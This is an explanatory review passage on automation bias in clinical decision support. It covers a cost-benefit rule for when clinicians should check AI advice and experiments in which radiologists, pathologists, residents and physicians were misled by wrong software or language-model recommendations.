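Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted researchers to compare how often people check with how often they should. On this view, an operator is complacent if she checks less often than is optimal, even if she misses nothing. If she checks more often, she takes attention from other tasks that need it. Aerossurance's aviation industry article *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacent behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design".

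By this standard, the finding that people detected only 33% of failures when automation was steadily reliable does not show complacency. To show it, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh would also have needed to know how many failures a person could catch while dividing attention ideally among all the tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a later attempt to calculate that ideal for a similar flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

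The model also gave the same optimal strategy however reliable the automation was, which seems to conflict with the premise that reliable systems need checking less often. The optimal strategy may depend heavily on the penalties a modeller chooses.

Manzey's group in Berlin used a simpler method, comparing the readings each student opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. This let them identify incomplete checking even when the aid was right and no harm followed. The method meets only part of Moray and Inagaki's demand, because a complete check is not always the best use of someone's time. A student who opened half the readings to keep up with her other tasks may have chosen sensibly, although the experimenters had told her to check.

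*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a similar distinction for AI advice. Under outcome grading, a person's reliance is appropriate if she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Under strategy grading, it is appropriate if she defers to the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. The definition of over-reliance in the chest-pain example is based on outcome, so a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied on it even if she had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would.

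*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) distinguishes three choices: working alone, accepting advice without checking it, and accepting advice provisionally and checking it. It weights each unchecked acceptance by how unreliable the AI is, so a clinician's unchecked acceptance of advice from a nearly perfect system would barely count as over-reliance.

### A rule for when to check

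A simple rule can help to decide when a check is worth making. Checking a recommendation does more good than accepting it unchecked when

e × d × H > c + (1 − e) × f × F

On the left, e is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. On the right, c is the burden of the check, f is the chance that checking leads the clinician to override correct advice, and F is the harm that override causes. H, c and F have to be in the same units.

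The last term is easy to forget. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that if false alarms did no harm, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. Suppose missing an error and overriding correct advice are equally harmful (H = F = 1), and a clinician who checks catches 60% of errors but overrides 0.5% of correct recommendations.

| Average effect of each check (invented figures) | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.5% |
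|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by catching errors | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| Harm caused by overriding correct advice | 0.495% | 0.4975% |
| Net benefit before time costs | +0.105% | −0.1975% |

In 10,000 recommendations with a 1% error rate, a clinician who checks every case catches 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides about 50 correct recommendations. At a 0.5% error rate, she catches only 30 of the 50 errors but still overrides about 50 correct recommendations. Her patients would then be better off if she checked nothing, even if checking took no time. The break-even error rate is about 0.83%.

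Accounting for her time raises that figure. With a 1% error rate, she has to make about 950 checks to prevent one more error than she causes. If each check takes two minutes, that is almost 32 hours of work, which is clearly worthwhile to prevent a death but probably not to prevent an unnecessary follow-up appointment.

Being more suspicious would not necessarily help, because a clinician who rejects more wrong advice this way will also reject more correct advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* uses a standard statistical model of detection, in which the evidence for an error varies at random around its true value. In that model, a clinician who catches 60% of errors while overriding 0.5% of correct advice could catch 80% with the same evidence and skill, but she would then override about 2.3% of correct advice. With a 1% error rate, she would catch 80 errors in 10,000 cases and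 override about 230 correct recommendations. To catch more errors without overriding more correct advice, she needs better evidence or greater skill.

Clinicians can also choose how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, derives a threshold error rate at or below which a worker should stop checking. Above that threshold, if each minute of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors, the best checking time increases with the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5%, each minute finds half of the remaining errors, and clinicians never override a correct recommendation. The best checking time is then three minutes per case if the system is wrong 4% of the time, two minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, and one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. At all three error rates, 0.5% of recommendations are errors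 that the clinician misses.

So improving the software from a 4% error rate to 0.5% would save her three minutes a case without making patients any safer, even if her trust were perfectly calibrated. Only further improvement would reduce the number of errors that reach patients. This pattern depends on how quickly checks find errors, and *Counting the Bandages* shows that it does not hold under other assumptions.

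A clinician who underestimates the AI's error rate can stop checking too soon. In the earlier example, the clinician who checked a fifth of her cases saw an error rate of 0.2% when the true rate was 2%. If checks catch half the errors, as hers did, and the rate of wrong overrides is the same as before, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1%. If she trusted her figure, she would stop checking, although checking every case would prevent about five more errors per 1,000 cases than it caused.

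It is hard to tell from an experiment whether people have trusted an AI too much. *Counting the Bandages* discusses a study in which researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that an AI model handled badly. Consultants who had the model finished faster than those without it and were wrong more often. They may have trusted the model too much, but people who judged its reliability correctly would also have checked little if they had little at stake. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate. The same doubt applies to many laboratory studies of automation, in which a wrong answer harms nobody.

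### When errors cluster

The rule gives different results for different patients if the software's errors cluster. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, 30 of them in a group of only 500 patients, and the other figures are the same as before.

| Cases checked | Errors caught | Correct advice overridden | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10,000 | 30 | about 50 | about −20 |
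| Only the 500 in the high-risk group | 18 | about 2 | about +16 |

With an overall error rate of 0.5%, checking every case does more harm than checking none. But checking only the high-risk group prevents about 16 more errors than it causes, and takes a twentieth of the work of checking every case.

A doctor can't easily tell from her own cases which patients belong to that group, because she sees too few of them. A hospital is much more likely to find the pattern if it compares the software's advice with final diagnoses across all its patients. Each hospital needs to make this comparison itself, because a doctor who arrives from a hospital with different patients or scanners may bring checking habits that were reasonable only there.

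Errors can also cluster in time, for example after a software update. If every case handled by the new version carried the same risk, about 360 consecutive correct recommendations would bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate down to the 0.83% break-even point, but someone would have to establish the right answer in each case. A clinician who sees ten recommendations a day would need seven working weeks to see that many. A hospital with 40 such clinicians would have enough cases in a day, though not necessarily enough final diagnoses. This is a good reason for checking more after an update and checking less once the results are in.

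The rule also leaves out what clinicians learn from checking. If everyone sensibly stops checking a system that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, nobody may notice when the rate rises to 4%. A hospital could look for such a rise by reviewing 200 randomly chosen cases after clinicians have acted on them, when the review can no longer lead anyone to override correct advice. It would expect to find about one error at the old rate and eight at the new one.

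*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) gives some evidence that targeted checking saves work. The study divides a fixed budget of human checks among tasks when nobody knows in advance where the AI's predictions are least dependable. Its method gives more checks to tasks that are more uncertain or important and fewer to those where a check costs more, and it updates the allocation as results arrive. It matched the accuracy of an equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human checks in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. The method was meant to estimate quantities accurately, not to protect individual patients, so the savings may not carry over to a hospital.

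### Hidden outcomes and unequal costs

A clinician who rarely learns what happened to her patients can't reliably estimate the terms in the rule. She may underestimate both the software's error rate and how often she overrides correct advice. For example, if she rejects a correct diagnosis and orders a scan that delays treatment, she and everyone else may see the scan as caution.

The same problem arises outside medicine. Aerossurance describes a team of British railway workers who walked back from a job in 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss with a train. The article also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, proposed replacing the label "complacency" with a distinction between failing to perceive a risk and being willing to tolerate it. A clinician who wrongly thinks the software is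 nearly perfect needs better information about its errors, but information alone will not change the mind of one who knows the error rate and still decides that checking isn't worth her time.

A clinician's decision to check less may be reasonable for her and still bad for her patients, because she saves the time while they bear most of the harm. Suppose the time spent on one check matters 0.1% as much as one harmful error. With the earlier figures, checking is then worthwhile above an error rate of about 1%. If she counts her own time in full but gives harm to the patient only a fifth of its true weight, she will stop checking whenever the rate is below about 1.65%, and so will skip worthwhile checks between those two rates. But checking also takes time from other patients, since in a crowded emergency department, spending two minutes checking the advice for one patient makes another wait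 two minutes longer.

Severity can matter more than any of this. If failing to recognise a torn aorta is 20 times as harmful as wrongly delaying treatment for a heart attack, checking does more good than harm, leaving aside the time it takes, whenever the chance of that error exceeds about 1 in 2,400. Comparing two blood-pressure readings already in the notes takes seconds, so the doctor should do it even if the software is almost always right. If a missed error would do only a fifth as much harm as a wrong override, as might be true of some minor drug warnings, the threshold rises to about 4%.

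A doctor who checks every recommendation equally will spend as long on a trivial warning as on a decision about blood thinners. If she runs short of time, she may skip the check that matters most.

### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Modeling AI Overreliance*, the effort of checking includes both looking at the evidence and finding the right answer if the AI's answer is wrong. In a hospital, a doctor may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a reason or order another test if she rejects it.

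The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that this kind of effort matters. According to the report, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took more work. The results of the original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), are more complicated.

The participants, crowdworkers in the United States, looked at ten tables from company reports. For each table, they saw a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly from an AI, and had to say whether it was correct. Beck and colleagues had written all the suggestions themselves, including deliberate errors. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The researchers scored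 the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, which Bengio and colleagues do not mention. These participants were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

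The extra work lowered both d and f, perhaps because people rejected suggestions only when they felt fairly sure. Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so there were many cases in which a missed error could reduce accuracy. In a clinic where 99% of recommendations are right, a similar fall in wrong overrides would affect far more cases. Making doctors give a reason for rejecting advice might then prevent more mistakes than it causes, but it could still do net harm if the errors they miss are much more serious.

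How often participants caught an error also depended a lot on its type. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion on one table where seeing why it was correct required specialist knowledge. A clinician checking software's advice outside her specialty could have the same problem, and her checks might make the advice worse.

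*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the value of a right answer. The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports the role of effort but not of value. They offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth only about 7.5p per person on average, so it is a weak test of what people would do with a patient's life at stake. The researchers also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best.

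It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, though three is a very short run. Attitudes seemed to matter more. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more favourable towards AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. But scepticism helps when four in seven suggestions are wrong, and the same people might do worse with software that is nearly always right.

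Beck and colleagues' study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. They also ask whether radiologists would behave the same way, which their results from crowdworkers can't answer. To stop extra work from discouraging corrections, they propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. In a hospital, this would make it easier for a doctor to reject both wrong and correct advice, so it would best suit decisions where accepting wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting correct advice.

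## What clinicians do when the recommendation is wrong

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students, pilots or crowdworkers. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt collected the early evidence on clinicians in a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies of automation bias in medicine and other fields. They suggested measuring the bias by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review included five medical studies of such switches, with rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong decision support made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, clinicians who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong with the bad advice.

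A rate of 6% to 11% can understate how often clinicians give up a right answer for wrong advice, depending on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose a clinician sees 100 cases, the advice is wrong in 10 of them, and she starts with the right answer in 8 of those 10. If she follows the advice every time, she makes 8 negative consultations. That is 8% of all cases, but 100% of the cases where wrong advice could have changed a right answer.

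### Older software for mammograms

The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since the late 1990s. The older programs placed many marks. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a sensitivity of around 90% for one widely used product and an average of two marks per case. Readers had to dismiss nearly all of those marks because very few women screened have cancer, but a mammogram with no marks could easily look safe to them.

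Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 British readers, most of them radiologists or radiographers, 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, half of them from women with cancer. They chose cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers (half, according to their abstract), either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. All the readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about five cancers in each set of 60 cases. The researchers kept the new set as similar as they could to the earlier ones so that readers wouldn't notice that the software was doing much worse.

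The readers using the software recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply too hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the software. When the software had not marked the cancer, the unaided readers recalled 46% of the women and the aided readers recalled 21%.

The second group came later, so readers were not randomly assigned to the groups. However, 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers, so the difference in qualifications should, if anything, have favoured the aided group. The aided readers were told to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. Either they did not do this, or they did and then changed their minds because marks were missing.

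Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied how computer-aided detection (CAD) affects ordinary screening, which a test set built around the software's failures can't show. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (2007) used records of 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities, seven of which began using CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, biopsies rose by 19.7% and the rate of cancer detection did not change.

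The extra false alarms look like commission errors on a large scale, but the records did not show which marks the radiologists had acted on, and a facility that had just bought new equipment may have changed in other ways. The effect was also much smaller in a later study of 1.6 million mammograms, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). At facilities that adopted the software, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity, the share of cancers found, stayed the same. Radiologists may have learned to ignore false marks, or newer versions of the software may have produced fewer.

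In both studies, radiologists with CAD found cancer about as well as before. If they overlooked some cancers because the software had not marked them, as Alberdi's readers apparently did, either this was rare or the software helped them find about as many others.

### AI suggestions on mammograms

Newer AI systems can suggest how suspicious a whole mammogram is, as well as marking an area. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when such a suggestion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*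 (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists therefore got only two or three of the 12 misleading cases right, and very experienced ones got five or six.

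The table compares radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but no radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If they would have classified 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have classified 70% correctly, right suggestions raised it by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. Wrong suggestions did a lot of harm in either case, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

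The experiment can't show how a clean record affects checking, because every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions at the start. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give other radiologists a wrong suggestion among the first ten cases and then compare the two groups on the same later cases. Ten is also a very short run. By the calculation used earlier for 100 correct outputs, ten correct outputs justify expecting an error rate of about 8% and are compatible with one as high as 26%. The true rate in the next 40 cases was 30%, so a radiologist who judged the system by the first ten would have trusted it too much, at least at first, through no fault of her own.

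According to RSNA's release, the average time per mammogram fell as the session went on. Radiologists would speed up if they had stopped checking, but also if they were getting used to an unfamiliar screen.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast screening service judge 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose cases that included real mistakes by the tool, 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

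For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect of what automation bias predicts. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women it wrongly flagged when working alone and 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall before they saw the AI's output. Only two did afterwards, even though the AI had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas were low, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

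Both results have another possible explanation. All ten readers worked without AI first, so if they had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI showed. Ruling this out would require a group that read the cases twice without AI. But the fall for missed cancers is very similar to the difference that Alberdi and colleagues found with separate groups. *The message matters*, a paper on how CAD should present its results, summarises laboratory experiments in which people were also more likely to miss a cancer when the software left it unmarked than when they had no software.

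Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of these cancers that readers missed rose from 29% to 61%, so looking less often seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

Like Manzey's students, some readers may have looked at the evidence without taking it in. RSNA (2025) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. That shift in attention helps the patient when the AI marks the right area, but it may draw the reader's attention away from a cancer the AI misses.

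### Estimates, anchoring and time pressure

Clinicians often have to give a number instead of choosing a category, which lets them follow advice partially. Rosbach and colleagues studied this with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with predictions from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second limit per image for half of the set.

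On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points when they had the AI. With the limit, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 points with the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues then counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI prediction. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side, in line with a correct one. So when experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though their estimates had become more accurate overall. Both can be true because a change from 24% to 26% barely affects the average error but can reverse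 the decision.

Some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often give different numbers when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

The ten-second limit did not make these harmful switches more common; there were 19 in each condition. Those made under the limit were further from the truth on average (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases and the results varied so widely.

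The clearest effect of time pressure was that the experts gave more weight to the AI. In the researchers' statistical model of the final estimate, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41 when there was no time limit. Under the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up close to 30%, on the other side of the threshold.

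Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but giving the AI about half the weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If two advisers are equally good and make different errors, the average of their estimates is usually better than either. However, experts still moved towards the AI when its predictions were poor, though less than when they were good, and this is worrying. The weights may somewhat overstate the AI's influence. An expert who looks at an image again can get closer to the truth without any help, and whenever the AI is accurate, this will look like a move towards the AI.

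### Whether experience protects clinicians

Experience helped in both experiments, but not equally against every kind of error. Among the pathology experts, each step up a four-step experience scale was associated with 0.06 less reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were much better than inexperienced ones at resisting suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. They scored 1.2 on a measure of how far such suggestions pulled their ratings, while inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0.

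*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result for brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

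In all these cases, the software flagged something that wasn't there. The experienced readers in Taib's experiment did far worse when the software missed a real finding. Mosier's more experienced pilots were likewise more prone to omission errors, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. One plausible reason is that an expert can examine and reject a false mark but has nothing specific to examine when a mark is missing. However, no experiment described here compared novices and experts on both kinds of error with the same software, and some of the expert groups were tiny. A cautious conclusion is that seniority offers some protection against false alarms but can't be relied on when the software misses something.

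### Electrocardiograms

Electrocardiogram machines were printing their own interpretations long before AI reached radiology. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 internal medicine residents interpret ten electrocardiograms, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. When the computer was right, residents identified 68.1% of the findings correctly if they saw its interpretation and 53.1% if they did not. When it was wrong, they identified 48.3% correctly if they saw its interpretation and 56.7% if they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

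The residents agreed with the computer's wrong interpretation 67.7% of the time when they saw it, but residents who had not seen it reached the same wrong conclusion 34.6% of the time. Residents would therefore have made about half of these mistakes anyway, and without the unaided readings for comparison, all of them would have counted as automation bias.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study of real patients whom a computer had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. Doctors rejected most of the wrong diagnoses, which is more reassuring than most of the laboratory results. Some of those who accepted one might have made the same mistake without the computer, but they still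 failed to catch its error.

### Prescribing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested both kinds of error at once in a simulation. David Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 Australian medical students in their last two years. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, three with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. Every list of requested drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. When the alerts were incorrect, the system warned against a safe drug but not the dangerous one.

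| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The instructions told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check them against a drug reference on the same screens. Some did, and students who overrode a false alert often explained that the reference listed no such problem.

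The 77.8% is harder to interpret because whenever the system failed to warn about the dangerous drug, it also gave a false warning about another. A student might have missed the dangerous drug because no alert appeared for it, or because the false alert took up her attention and made her think she had found the problem. A scenario in which the system was working but gave no alerts would separate these explanations.

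Lyell and colleagues expected automation bias to be worse when checking was harder. They made some scenarios more complex by giving students 17 pieces of information about the patient and the drugs instead of 6, which meant more possible interactions to consider. They also interrupted students during some of the simpler scenarios to have them work out a dose. Neither change had a clear effect on errors caused by wrong alerts. But students working without alerts didn't miss significantly more dangerous drugs in the more complex scenarios either, so the extra information may not have made the task much harder, and the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias when checking is difficult.

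What students looked up seems to matter more. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera linked these errors to less use of the drug reference. This agrees with the Berlin experiments, in which students who opened fewer readings were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In both cases, though, students chose how much to check, and those who checked carefully may also have known more or tried harder.

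### Advice from language models

Doctors who consult a language model get a whole argument to assess, and a trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps them assess it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

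Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

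Both scores cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. But everyone in the trial received the model's recommendations, so part of that drop comes from the second group missing out on correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented many errors or none. The trial does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect physicians from bad advice, even when they were free to ignore it.

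Sometimes there is no clear right answer to compare with the advice. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), Hussain, Lam and colleagues asked 32 physicians to choose treatments for 12 fictional patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The physicians saw the results of an invented clinical trial and the predictions of an invented machine learning model. When the two disagreed, most physicians chose the treatment that the model favoured. This could be automation bias, since randomised trials are usually the stronger evidence, but it could also be reasonable, since a trial gives the average result for its participants and a good model might better predict the result for a particular patient. Whether the physicians were wrong depends on how well the model had been validated, which a doctor will often not know.

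### When clinicians reject the advice

Under-reliance was also common in the same experiments. Lyell's students overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, each time prescribing the drug despite the warning. The pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the predictions were right.

Clinicians may even trust a machine less than a colleague. Gaube and colleagues tested this in *Do as AI Say* (2021) by giving radiologists and other physicians advice on chest X-rays. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but the other physicians, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, did not. In this task, wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. Radiologists' quality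 ratings were also a poor guide to whether the advice would mislead them.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that the odds of radiologists correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from a commercial AI as when it came from another radiologist. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women and could see the first reader's marks. Telling them whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

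This could mean that the radiologists were more suspicious of the AI, or that its errors were easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits, which are often easy to identify, but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. Most of the difference between AI and human first readers came from false alarms like these, so the result does not contradict evidence that clinicians are vulnerable when software misses something. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a human did) because the AI raised so many false alarms.

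### What this implies for ordinary practice

Nearly all of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The share was 30% in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, almost half in Taib's, and half of the scenarios with alerts in Lyell's. Participants who notice several errors may become more careful, as Manzey's students did after an early failure, so the experiments may underestimate how often clinicians miss a rare error by a system with an excellent record. They could also overestimate it, because participants know that their mistakes won't harm patients and may be less careful than they would be at work.

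How researchers choose the errors also affects the results. Dratsch's group and the Pakistani trial used invented errors, so the advice could be wrong about cases that clinicians would normally find easy. Real software probably fails more often on cases that are also hard for people. Clinicians would get many of those cases wrong without any advice, so a study that counts every wrong answer matching the software's as automation bias will exaggerate the software's influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, used this definition. Tsai's study of residents shows how much difference a comparison with unaided answers can make.

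Written vignettes also leave out much of what might catch an error in a hospital, such as a nurse who questions a prescription, a second blood test or a patient who fails to improve. They measure the clinician's first decision, which harms a patient only if it is wrong and is not corrected in time. But vignettes also leave out the other patients waiting to be seen, and in Parasuraman's experiments, having other tasks to do made people stop monitoring.

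Automation bias can have a large effect in the cases where software fails but a small effect across all patients. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and its software misses 6 of the cancers. If readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those six, as in Taib's experiment, they will miss about two more cancers. The software would make up for this if it helped readers find about two more of the other 54, an increase of just under four percentage points.

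Sánchez (2026) reviewed several of these experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm. The evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate is stronger, because this happened in mammography, prescribing and written diagnosis, in experiments that used different software and produced the errors in different ways.

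Incident reports are unlikely to settle how often this happens in hospitals, because someone must first notice the error and connect it to the software. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes a malfunction that went unnoticed for years. At one American hospital, an alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system.

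## Whether relying on AI weakens clinicians' own skills

A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation because she didn't check it may still catch the next one. But if years of using the software have weakened her ability to recognise its errors, checking more often won't help much. Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours or weeks, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

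A 2025 framework in the New England Journal of Medicine named three risks of relying on AI together, according to *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, an article from the medical education company OnlineMedEd. Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of unaided practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because the AI did the work during the clinician's training. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors and making them even when working alone.

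A momentary lapse in checking differs from all of these because the clinician still has the skill but did not use it. The table shows how each idea applies to the patient with a torn aorta.

| | What goes wrong | How researchers could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary lapse | The doctor knows that she should compare the blood pressure in both arms, but accepts the software's diagnosis without doing so | She works as well as ever without the software |
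| Deskilling | A consultant who used to recognise torn aortas no longer thinks of them | She does worse alone than she did before she had the software |
| Never-skilling | A junior doctor never learned to compare the pressures, because software always screened for tears | She does worse alone than doctors who trained without the software |
| Mis-skilling | A doctor has learned from the software to call this kind of pain a heart attack | Her errors when working alone match the software's |

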